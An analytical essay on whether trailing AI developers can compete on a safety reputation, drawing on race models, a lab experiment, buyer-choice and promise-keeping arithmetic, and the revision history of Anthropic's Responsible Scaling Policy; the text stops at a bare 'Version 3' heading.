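# Safety reputation as a competitive strategy for trailing AI developers

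## What it means to compete on safety from behind

A few companies build the most capable AI models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. They compete mainly on price and what their models can do. A company can also compete on safety, by persuading customers, officials and job candidates that it takes more care than its rivals to prevent its models from causing harm. Anthropic is the best-known case, and it adopted this approach when other companies had better models.

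The leader is the developer with the most capable model at a given time. A trailing developer, or challenger, is one whose best model is less capable. The gap between them is measured in test scores or in months. A six-month gap means the challenger's best model today roughly matches the leader's best from six months ago. Positions can change fast. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, describes new models from OpenAI and Google beating Anthropic's on some coding and reasoning tests in late 2025, before Anthropic retook the top of most rankings with its next release.

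### Speed or trust

Most people expect a trailing developer to cut safety work. Testing and safeguards delay releases and take money, computing power and skilled people that could go into catching up. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) describe in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* how one company's cut improves its own expected place and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to cut too. In this race to the bottom, which researchers have also modelled mathematically, the companies can finish in much the same order as if they had all been careful, but with more dangerous products.

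The argument assumes that coming first is worth a lot, which may not be true. Askell and colleagues, who were all at OpenAI at the time, concede this and describe their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios. A company that arrives later can borrow from the front-runner's research, and it knows more about what customers want and what regulators will demand. Some business scholars think these advantages often outweigh those of going first. Leaders also feel the pressure when a rival is close behind, but less so when they are far ahead.

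The counterargument is that a company that cannot offer the best model or win on speed has to offer something else, and that may be trust. A delay may also hurt it less than it would hurt the leader, since a company in third place that ships a month late is probably still in third place.

A developer's safety reputation is how careful outsiders believe it is, which may differ from how careful it really is. The safety premium is whatever extra sales, price, access or labour that reputation brings. The strategy works commercially if the premium is worth more than the safety work costs, including any sales lost because the work puts the developer further behind its competitors.

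Three groups could pay the premium:

- Businesses can pay more, or hand over work they would not give to a supplier they distrust. A Salesforce executive told Kahn that the company's own customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it towards Anthropic because they thought its model more secure.
- Governments can give contracts, access to sensitive work and a hearing when they write rules. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year contract worth $200 million in July 2025.
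- Staff can give scarce skill, sometimes for less than a rival would pay. Kahn reports that Anthropic's mission helped it keep people while Meta was reportedly offering some researchers hundreds of millions of dollars.

All three examples are consistent with a safety premium, but none separates it from other causes. A bank may prefer a secure model for reasons that have little to do with the developer's views on the future of humanity, and a researcher may stay at a company because of their equity.

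### Two kinds of safety

"Safety" covers two rather different goods, and much of the difficulty in judging the strategy comes from sliding between them.

Product safety protects the buyer from problems such as errors, data leaks and harmful output. An insurer that uses a model to answer questions about claims bears the cost if the model invents a policy clause or a stranger tricks it into disclosing someone's file. The insurer therefore has an ordinary commercial reason to pay for a model that avoids these failures.

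Catastrophic-risk safety protects everyone from large-scale harm, so most of the benefit goes to people other than the buyer. The standard example is the misuse of an AI system to build a biological weapon. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether someone can do this depends on what safeguards the developer has put in place and how it tests them. The insurer benefits from those safeguards only as much as anybody else does, and it benefits equally if another customer pays for them, so it has little reason to pay.

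Economists call such effects on outsiders externalities. Askell and colleagues illustrate them with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault. Bad brakes endanger pedestrians, who had no say in the choice of car, as well as the people inside it. Drivers will pay for good brakes to protect themselves, and the same brakes protect pedestrians. But nearly all the benefit of safeguards against biological weapons goes to people other than the AI developer's customers.

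The law can make the developer bear some of the cost, but only as much as the developer can pay, and a large enough disaster would cost more than any company or insurer could pay. Askell and colleagues expect companies to give too little weight to these extreme cases.

The two kinds overlap in places. Kahn writes that many business customers find it harder to push Claude into producing problematic output, such as instructions for a bioweapon, company secrets or hate speech. Preventing bioweapon instructions belongs to catastrophic-risk safety, but buyers have some stake in it too, because no retailer wants its shopping assistant in the news for explaining how to culture a pathogen. However, the retailer would pay only to avoid the embarrassment, which is a tiny part of the harm. That gives the developer no reason to spend on dangers that would never be traced to a particular customer's product.

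A company could earn money from its work on preventing disasters mostly through what buyers infer from it. Buyers cannot inspect a model's safety, and developers do not fully understand their models either. Speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said of AI models that "we grow them more than we build them". Buyers therefore judge the company instead. They may reason that a company that spends heavily on preventing disasters probably takes care over data leaks as well.

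This inference has some basis, because some of the same research serves both purposes. Alignment, the effort to make models act as people intend, bears on both whether a model follows an insurer's instructions and whether a much stronger one stays under human control. Interpretability, the study of why a model produces its output, is useful in the same two ways. Amodei told Kahn that Anthropic had found "synergies" between its safety work and what businesses want to buy.

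The inference can still go wrong in either direction. A model with excellent safeguards against weapons research may be bad at arithmetic. More worryingly, customers learn about product safety from daily use, but they may learn nothing about catastrophic-risk safety until something terrible happens. If they treat product safety as proof of catastrophic-risk safety, a developer could earn a reputation for both by making reliable software, and spend less on the catastrophic-risk safeguards that protect everyone else.

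### Anthropic

Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), several former employees say the group left mainly because it thought OpenAI's leaders were neither serious enough about safety nor trustworthy enough to control such a powerful technology. Some add that personal conflict between Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, played a part.

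The founders also firmly believed in making models bigger. Four of the seven had worked on the paper that set out "scaling laws", the finding that models improve predictably with more data, computing power and size. Hobart (2026) argues in *Understanding Anthropic* that this was the company's one big bet from the start. Being right about scale is therefore another possible explanation for Anthropic's later success.

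Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Companies file this document with the US securities regulator before selling shares, and misstatements in it carry legal liability. The directors have considerable discretion over how to balance these interests. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees with no financial stake, generally has the power to elect most of the directors.

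Since September 2023, Anthropic has also had a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a published framework for catastrophic risks that it describes as its voluntary safety policy.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic set out to show that a careful developer can also succeed as a business, and to get AI companies to compete on safety. This kind of competition, in which one developer's safety practices push its rivals to match or exceed them, is called a race to the top. Amodei has an obvious interest in describing the company this way, but it would be an odd aim to invent as a sales pitch, because success would remove the distinction that makes Anthropic's safety reputation profitable.

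In 2023 Anthropic was behind OpenAI, which had the strongest model, and it still had fewer than 200 employees late that year. Hobart admits finding it hard to take Anthropic seriously as a business, because a more cautious, less commercial OpenAI sounded like a joke. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both released in 2024, changed that.

By 2026 Anthropic was one of the leaders. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put it in "pole position", ahead of OpenAI, and credited its early focus on business customers. Karpf (2026), who thinks a race for market share is likely to lead to terrible outcomes, agreed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* in September that Anthropic was winning that race. Both were looking largely at the business, and a company can lead in sales without having the best model. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's models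 did poorly against OpenAI's for a time in the third quarter. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and the company ended the day with a market value of $1.75 trillion, according to Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*.

One company has both trailed and led, so its history can help show whether a safety reputation helps a challenger and whether the safety work continues after the challenger succeeds. But this is a single case, and the company's models were improving rapidly in the years when its reputation was supposed to be helping it, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

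### What the strategy's success turns on

The first question is whether the premium for safety is big enough, because it is unclear how large a gap in capability trust can make up for, if any. Kahn's own reporting suggests that Claude won business customers largely because it did better at tasks they cared about, especially coding. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), the company told prospective investors that the returns on its safety investments were unclear and that it had to keep releasing models to stay competitive.

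Any developer can say it is careful, so the claim alone should persuade nobody. A costly signal is an act that shows a quality because someone who lacks that quality would lose too much by doing it. Holding back a finished model might be one, and so might letting outsiders watch the work. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. A promise's value as a signal depends on how much it would hurt the developer to keep it and whether outsiders can tell if the developer has done so.

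The groups that are supposed to reward caution may also want different things, so a developer that satisfies one may lose another. While Anthropic was winning business customers and a Pentagon contract, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, was accusing it of exaggerating threats to obtain rules that suited it. Employees who joined a developer because of its mission can also become its harshest critics. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September 2026, wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were both "gambling with our lives".

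Rivals can publish safety policies too. If they copy the documents and vocabulary, is one company still more careful than the others, and can buyers tell which?

Finally, the challenger may catch up, and a delay that once mattered little can then lose it the lead. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) that if safety decisions hurt the bottom line, the share price will react and investors will have reason to apply pressure. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that the company's systems are safe, and not to bend to business or political pressure. A few weeks earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. It is unclear which of them would prove right if a rival were about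 to overtake Anthropic while Anthropic's own model needed three more months of testing.

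## Working out whether safety can make up for weaker models

The argument that a trailing developer will cut safety work has a mathematical version, which shows what a safety strategy has to overcome and what the argument leaves out.

### A race without customers

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first truly powerful AI. The journal *AI & Society* published the paper in 2016, and many later models of AI races build on it. It works like this:

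1. Each team has a capability, c. Chance decides it, and every value between 0 and some maximum is equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is c − s, so every precaution slows the team down. The highest score wins.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
5. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's AI works.

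The letter e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Commercial interest is enough to produce enmity in this sense, even without hatred. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, suggest that a company might be less bothered by losing if coming first brings no great advantage.

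Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To overtake a leader whose safety is s, the second team has to drop its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to it, because that is the chance that its AI works. Losing is worth (1 − e)s. The second team therefore does better by overtaking whenever s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which rearranges to s > Δ/e. To avoid being overtaken, the leader has to keep its safety at or below Δ/e, unless its lead is at least e, in which case it can be completely safe.

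With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, which means a 75% chance of disaster. Any more safety would give the second team a reason to overtake the leader. If the leader chose 0.5, for example, the second team could win with safety just under 0.3, which would be worth almost 0.3 to it, compared with (1 − 0.8) × 0.5 = 0.1 for losing. At 0.25, winning and losing are both worth 0.05 to the second team, so it has no reason to try to win.

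The more capable team always wins in this version of the model, so the second team's willingness to take risks gains it nothing and only forces the leader to be reckless. The second team would be better off if it could commit to complete safety. The leader could then be completely safe too and still win, and the second team's expected payoff would rise from 0.05 to 0.2. This is a reason for a trailing team to be cautious, but an odd one for a business, since the cautious team still loses the race. The leader would also have to believe the second team's promise, and the model gives the team no way to make a believable one.

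The model also leaves out customers, so no team can gain business by being careful. Safety only subtracts from a team's score. The model therefore cannot be evidence that a safety reputation is unprofitable.

Armstrong and his co-authors found that the danger is lowest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Published test scores move the AI industry away from that condition. But according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a model by Fudenberg and Koh implies that hidden capabilities make it harder for two companies to keep to a slower pace. It is not obvious which effect would be larger in practice.

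### Income along the way

Real developers also earn money before anyone wins the race. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) includes these earnings in its model. Developers share a market in every round and compete for a large prize at the end. Careful developers pay for safety each round and move more slowly, while careless ones risk a setback that destroys their winnings.

The length of the race matters a great deal. When the prize is close, it far outweighs the income from each round, and carelessness spreads unless a setback is very likely. If carelessness makes developers 50% faster, careful behaviour takes over only when the risk of a setback exceeds 78%, although developers as a group would be better off being careful once the risk passes 33%. When the prize is far away, the income from each round counts for more, and careful strategies can win.

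A safety strategy makes more sense for a company that expects to sell software for decades than for one that expects the contest to end in three years. This is awkward for Anthropic, whose leaders talk about very powerful AI arriving soon.

Han and his co-authors also included a chance that someone exposes a careless developer, which then earns nothing for that round. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, attribute the loss to customers who stop adopting the product because of safety concerns. This is a crude version of demand for safety, and it can make being careful more profitable. Suppose a market is worth 4 per round, safety costs 1 and carelessness gives the same 50% speed advantage, leaving aside the setback and the final prize. If nobody ever exposes carelessness, a careful developer with a careless rival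 earns 0.6 per round and would earn 2 by being careless too. If exposure happens half the time, the careful developer earns 1.8 and would earn only 1.5 by being careless. Being careful becomes more profitable once the chance of exposure passes about 43%.

That is a high rate of exposure for something customers cannot easily see, and later papers have modelled who might do the exposing. In *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), users can refuse to adopt AI at all, and developers become trustworthy when users base their trust on how effective the regulators are, provided regulating is not too expensive. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), users also decide how often to check a system's output, but weak enforcement can still let unsafe developers survive.

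### The race in a laboratory

These models assume that developers respond to incentives in particular ways. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested this assumption with people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 340 completed the experiment.

Each participant played a company racing against one other. In every round both chose Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The payoffs per round were as follows:

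| Player's choice | Payoff if rival chooses Safe | Payoff if rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The player who was ahead at the end won another 100 units (£2), which the players split if they tied. Only winners who had chosen Unsafe risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The risk grew with the proportion of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

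Participants chose Unsafe 58% of the time from the second round on. The researchers had predicted in advance that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general appetite for risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The finding about falling behind came from a later, exploratory analysis.

That analysis's best estimate is that, after a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34%. For a player who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe, being one step behind would raise that chance to 57%. The analysis doesn't give a simple percentage for how much more often lagging players chose Unsafe.

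This is weaker evidence than the paper's title implies. The result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out each player's first move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, with those in front slightly more likely to choose it again. When the researchers combined these cases, they found no clear effect of race position. The rival's last move was a much better predictor. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe more than doubled if the rival had just chosen it.

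The design also gave lagging players little alternative to choosing Unsafe, because no customers would choose a company for being careful. Against a rival who always chose Unsafe, a player who always chose Safe could expect to earn 5.4 units. A player who also always chose Unsafe could expect 27.2 units on average when the maximum risk was 60%, and 6.8 even when it was 90%.

A game like this can show how people respond to given incentives, and it is some evidence that carelessness spreads, but it cannot show how often companies behave this way. Participants had two minutes for each decision and could earn a bonus of at most £5, whereas a company can spend months on a decision and has customers, lawyers and employees who may resign. Setbacks in the game also hurt only the player who took the risk, while a company can impose much of the harm on other people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*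 (2026) notes that liability and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome of such races.

### When markets, courts and regulators reward care

Speed is valuable in the drug industry too, but drug companies do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that customers, courts and regulators make established industries bear more of the cost of their own failures. They set out what each group needs to do this effectively.

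For the market to reward safety, buyers need accurate information about how safe a product is, either before they buy it or from the harm it does afterwards. They also have to prefer safer products enough to pay less for risky ones or refuse them. The company has to know how safe its product is, and care enough about the long run that losing the trust of customers and regulators outweighs the gain from a quick sale.

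Courts can help when buyers cannot judge a product in advance, but someone must be able to trace the harm to the company and make it pay. That is hard when the harm is spread thinly over many people, as with a general loss of trust in online information. Regulators can act before anything goes wrong, but only if they can measure the risk. Regulators who cannot may be too strict or too lenient, and companies may move to a country with looser rules.

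Askell and her co-authors expected all of this to be weaker for AI than for most products, partly because neither buyers nor developers can fully judge how safe a model is. Developers may sincerely overestimate how safe their own models are. Buyers can wait to see which products fail, but waiting is a bad plan if a failure could be irreversible.

Their last worry is sudden progress. If one company could jump years ahead of everyone else, winning would depend little on what customers thought of its earlier products, and lawsuits would come too late. The short race in the model by Han and his co-authors poses the same problem.

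A trailing developer can use these conditions as a checklist. A company selling to hospitals that test products carefully, can sue and answer to a regulator is in a much better position to profit from safety than one selling a chatbot to teenagers. The same company could be in both positions with different products.

### Adding buyers

None of these models has a buyer choosing between a more capable product and a safer one. A simple way to add one is to suppose that each buyer picks the product with the highest value, where

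value = capability − price + θ × perceived safety

Capability here means what the model's abilities are worth to the buyer, for example in thousands of dollars a year. Perceived safety is measured in points on some scale, and θ (theta) is how much the buyer would pay for one more point, in the same units as capability. θ differs between buyers, and a buyer with a θ of zero does not care about safety. The figures from here on are chosen to make the arithmetic easy and are not estimates of the real market.

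Suppose the leader and the challenger charge the same price. The leader's model is worth g more to every buyer, and buyers think the challenger's is 3 points safer. A buyer will choose the challenger if 3θ is greater than g, that is, if θ is greater than g/3. If θ is spread evenly between 0 and 2, the fraction of buyers who choose the challenger is (2 − g/3)/2, or 1 − g/6.

If the challenger really is 3 points safer but buyers perceive only half the difference, its share falls to 1 − g/3, or to zero once g reaches 3.

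| Gap in capability (g) | Challenger's share if buyers perceive the full difference | Challenger's share if buyers perceive half of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 67% |
| 3 | 50% | 0% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% |

Perception matters more as the gap widens. If the perceived difference in safety halves, the challenger loses a fifth of its customers at a gap of 1 and all of them at a gap of 3. A company in the latter position might gain more by helping buyers see how safe its product already is than by making it safer. Unfortunately, it might also gain more by exaggerating the product's safety.

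A price difference affects the challenger's share in the same way as a capability gap. If the capability gap is 1 and the challenger charges 2 more than the leader, it keeps half the market, the same share as if the gap were 3 and prices were equal. The challenger can therefore use its safety premium to charge more or to win more customers, but more of one means less of the other. The leader can also cut its own price by 2, which has the same effect on the challenger's share as the challenger charging 2 more.

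The calculation so far assumes that safety work doesn't affect capability, but it can widen the gap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a company that delays a release for extra testing and loses market share to less cautious competitors. Suppose the challenger starts 1 unit behind, and each point of perceived safety it gains widens the gap by half a unit. If it does no safety work, it sells nothing at equal prices, because the leader's model is better and no less safe. With 1 point of safety, the gap grows to 1.5 and the challenger gets 25% of the market. With 3 points, the gap grows to 2.5, but its share rises to 58%. A small safety effort does worse than a large one here because the challenger needs enough of a safety advantage to make up for its weaker model.

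A developer that starts one unit of capability ahead faces the opposite incentive, because it already wins every customer at equal prices and safety work can only lose it some. Adding three points of safety would lower its capability by 1.5 units, leave it half a unit behind and send about 8% of buyers to its rival. This is a good argument that safety suits a challenger better than a leader, at least commercially. It is also a reason to worry that a successful challenger might cut back on safety once it is in front.

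If buyers perceive only half of those 3 points, though, the challenger's 58% shrinks to 17%.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that buyers can trade capability for safety in small amounts, but some tasks require a minimum level of capability. If a bank wants to convert its old software to a modern programming language and the challenger's model cannot do it, the bank gains nothing from the model's safety. However high its θ, the bank will buy from the leader or do without. If half of all buyers have a task like this, and they value safety about as much as everyone else, the challenger's share at a gap of 1 falls from 83% to about 42%.

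If both models can summarise a customer's letter perfectly well, the leader's extra ability is worth nothing for that job, and every buyer who cares even slightly about safety will choose the challenger.

A gap in test scores is a poor guide to whether a trailing developer can compete on safety. A better method is to list the tasks buyers want done, count how many both models can do and how many only the leader's can do, and estimate how much money is in each group. The answer will change as models improve. The challenger's next release may be able to do tasks that only the leader's model could do before, while the leader's next release adds new tasks that only its model can do.

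Spreading θ evenly is another convenient assumption. Suppose instead that 10% of buyers have a θ of 2 and the rest do not care about safety at all. The challenger then gets 10% of the market at any gap below 6. It could fall much further behind without losing buyers, but it could not grow past 10% without a competitive model. Sales figures would be needed to tell which distribution is closer to the truth.

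The developer and its customers may also share the financial benefit of a safer model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to an AI model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot for customers. The agencies lose money when the chatbot misbehaves, for example by giving legal advice without being qualified to do so. The developer does not bear these losses directly, but it can charge more for a safer model, with the fee settled by bargaining.

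Tsoy finds that competition generally makes the agencies invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. This contradicts the usual view that competition destroys safety. The developer may still invest too little, because it does not receive the full value of its investment. As a rough illustration, if a safety improvement saves an agency $100,000 a year and the two sides split the saving evenly, the developer will not spend more than $50,000 a year on it for that customer.

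The model covers everyday errors but not catastrophic risks. The buyer formula has a similar limit because θ mostly reflects what safety is worth to the buyer.

### Whether the developer will keep its promise

Buyers act on how safe they believe a developer is, so a developer could collect the premium without doing the safety work. Economists have studied this problem for ordinary products whose quality is hard to check before buying.

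Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, imagine a company that can make either a good product or a cheap, bad one, and no court that will enforce its promises. If it sells the bad one as good, every customer finds out and never trusts it again. They show that this threat is not enough to keep the company honest if competition has pushed the price of the good product down to what it costs to make. The company then earns nothing extra by staying honest, so it loses nothing by getting caught. Customers realise this and refuse to pay for quality.

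The solution is for customers to pay more than the good product costs to make, so that the company has future profits to lose. Klein and Leffler credit the idea to Adam Smith, who thought goldsmiths earned high wages because customers had to trust them with precious metals. In 1983 the economist Carl Shapiro pointed out that this premium also has to repay the company for the early period when it supplied good products to people who did not yet trust it. A challenger with a safety strategy starts in that position, paying for the safety work first and earning the premium later, if at all.

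A simple version of the condition for keeping a promise is

πδ/(1 − δ) ≥ G

Here π is the yearly premium left after paying for the safety work. G is the one-off gain from breaking the promise, such as the profit from releasing a model three months before the promised tests are complete. The discount factor, δ, is what a dollar next year is worth today. Next year's premium is worth πδ today, the following year's πδ², and so on forever. The left-hand side is the sum of these values.

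If the premium is $1 billion a year and δ is 0.9, the future premium is worth $1 billion × 0.9/0.1 = $9 billion. The developer should therefore keep any promise if breaking it would gain the developer less than $9 billion.

Now suppose there is a 30% chance each year that the premium ends for good, even if the developer behaves perfectly. Rivals might match its safety work, or the leader might get so far ahead that buyers stop caring. This lowers δ from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so the future premium is worth $1 billion × 0.63/0.37, or about $1.7 billion. A developer that could gain $5 billion by breaking its promise would now break it, though it would have kept it without this added risk.

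This is a serious problem for AI companies because positions in the industry change quickly. Even if the premium grows by 20% a year for as long as it lasts, its value rises only from $1.7 billion to about $3.1 billion, far below $9 billion.

The condition also suggests that a challenger's promises are most at risk when it is either far behind the leader or level with it. If it is far behind, few buyers will pay for its safety, so it has little premium to protect. If it is level, the premium may be large, but it also has a lot to gain from releasing a model early and taking first place. A challenger at a moderate distance, with many loyal customers and no immediate chance of winning, has the strongest reasons to keep its promises.

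The premium needed to prevent cheating is also higher when broken promises are harder to detect. Klein and Leffler assume that every customer learns about a broken promise immediately. If customers find out more slowly, or new customers keep arriving who have not heard, cheating is more profitable. If there is only an even chance that anyone ever finds out, the threatened loss in the first example falls from $9 billion to $4.5 billion. With the 30% yearly risk as well, it falls to about $850 million. Broken promises about catastrophic risks are hard to detect, because a developer could skip a test for dangerous capabilities and usually nothing would happen.

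These calculations assume that managers care only about money. Klein and Leffler state this assumption, and Askell and her co-authors treat it as a deliberate worst case, because people who run and work for AI companies generally do not want to hurt anyone. A developer whose leaders care about safety for its own sake might keep a promise that costs it far more than the premium is worth. But outsiders would struggle to distinguish it from a developer that cared only about the premium.

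## Making a safety promise that outsiders can believe

Whether outsiders should believe a safety promise depends on how much it costs to keep, whether they can check that the developer is keeping it, and how hard it is to withdraw. A promise to pay customers $1 million whenever a model leaks their data does well on all three. A developer with leaky models would lose a lot of money, the customer will probably notice the leak, and a court can enforce the payment.

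Promises about catastrophic risks are harder to write this way, because most of the people they protect have no contract with the developer and no way of knowing what it does. Anthropic tried anyway with its Responsible Scaling Policy. It has issued nine versions in under three years, and the promise in the recent ones is very different from the one in 2023.

### The promise of 2023

Anthropic (2023) issued version 1.0 on 19 September. The policy dealt only with catastrophes that an AI model directly causes, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic borrowed the structure from the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) matched a degree of dangerous capability with a set of safeguards:

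- **ASL-1** was for models that obviously posed no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. They needed no safeguards.
- **ASL-2** was for models with early signs of dangerous abilities that were not yet much use to an attacker. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at this level. Most of the safeguards were things it already did, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests.
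- **ASL-3** was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and keep running without human help. Before training one, Anthropic had to make it unlikely that criminals or terrorists could steal the model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone needs to run it. Before releasing one, it had to let leading experts try to get dangerous help from the model, and they had to fail.
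- **ASL-4** and above had no definition yet. Anthropic promised to write one for ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model.

Anthropic also promised to test for signs of the next level every three months, and whenever a model's "effective compute" had grown fourfold. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in training methods. The tests were supposed to give warning with a sixfold margin. If a model would become dangerous at 60 units of effective compute, the tests should detect the warning signs at about 10. A model that passed at just under 10 would be tested again by 40, still well short of 60.

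If a model triggered a test before the next level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic had to stop training. It could resume if it found that the test had been too cautious and wrote a better one into the policy. Otherwise it had to wait until it had defined the next level and put the security measures in place. If the model had already passed the next level, the company had to lock down the weights immediately and consider deleting them. In bold type near the start, Anthropic wrote that it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards fell behind. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, which makes the commitment more believable because a company that would go bankrupt by pausing is unlikely to pause.

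Anthropic also wrote in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not justify its own, because that reasoning would lead to a race to the bottom. The one exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic might then loosen its rules substantially, but only in consultation with governments.

Anthropic's board had to approve any change to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company had to publish the change before it took effect. An employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, would report to both the board and the Trust every quarter.

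In its announcement, Anthropic reassured customers that the policy would not alter current uses of Claude or disrupt its availability, and compared the policy to the safety testing that cars and aircraft undergo before they are sold. Customers would keep their existing models during a pause, but those models would fall behind as the leader's kept improving.

Anthropic hoped that other leading developers would adopt the same system, so that each would have to solve its safety problems before building a stronger model. Amodei maintains that this race to the top works even for a company that isn't in the lead, though less powerfully. By early 2026, eleven other companies had followed with similar frameworks, at least on paper.

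Anthropic gave up little when it made its 2023 promise, though keeping it could later become a heavy burden. The company trailed OpenAI, its model was at ASL-2, and it did not expect the ASL-3 requirements to constrain it for another year or two. Outsiders could check very little, because Anthropic ran the tests, decided whether the tests had been too cautious, and promised to publish results only "where possible". The board could also withdraw the promise at any time, so the main thing holding the company to it was the embarrassment of breaking it in public.

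### Tightening and loosening

Anthropic has since revised the policy eight times, in both directions:

| Version | Tighter | Looser |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Burden of proof on Anthropic to show a model is safely below a threshold; new threshold for automating AI research; written reports on capabilities and safeguards | Tests every six months instead of three; no fixed sixfold margin; early self-replication no longer a trigger for ASL-3; wider escape clause |
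| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes | No promise to define the next level in advance |
| 2.2, May 2025 | | No need for ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Regular public reports on overall risk, including risk from some unreleased models; dated safety goals | No general duty to pause; strongest security measures now only a recommendation to the industry |
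| 3.1, April 2026 | Clearer statement that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit | |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Power for the Trust to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Revised threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, with no clear direction | |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Duty to disclose that a public report has redactions | Full reports for at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff; narrower threshold for automated AI research |

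The most important tightening of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* came in version 2.0 (2024). If the company could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it, which meant applying more safeguards.

In the same update, Anthropic admitted some failures. Its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) lists a round of tests that finished three days late, tests that left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities, and tests in one area that weren't explicitly designed around the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that none of this had posed more than minimal risk. Outsiders could trust the company more because it published faults that nobody else could have found, or less because it then relaxed some of the rules it had failed to meet.

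Anthropic also brought back an excuse it had ruled out in 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces how the policy's narrow emergency clause expanded. From version 2.0, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if any rival without equivalent protection had passed a threshold or was about to. It would then have to admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act. The clause was in a footnote, and many readers seem to have missed it.

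The first serious test of the policy came in May 2025, when Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards. It took this precaution without proof that its models were dangerous, because they passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge and it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. Anthropic (2026) says the policy led it to build better classifiers, which are systems that screen users' requests and Claude's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons.

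That is the best evidence that the policy changed what Anthropic did. But Anthropic had also made the standard easier to meet that month. Its security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders or employees working for a foreign state. Anthropic argued that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. That may well be right, but the ASL-3 standard outsiders saw Anthropic meet was one it had just relaxed.

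Two months earlier, Anthropic had also dropped its promise to define each level before building models at the level below. It therefore reached ASL-3 without the full description of ASL-4 it had promised in 2023. Anthropic says it put the ASL-3 safeguards in place at reasonable cost, so keeping its promise to add them is only weak evidence that it would have kept the much more expensive promise to stop training.

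### Version 3

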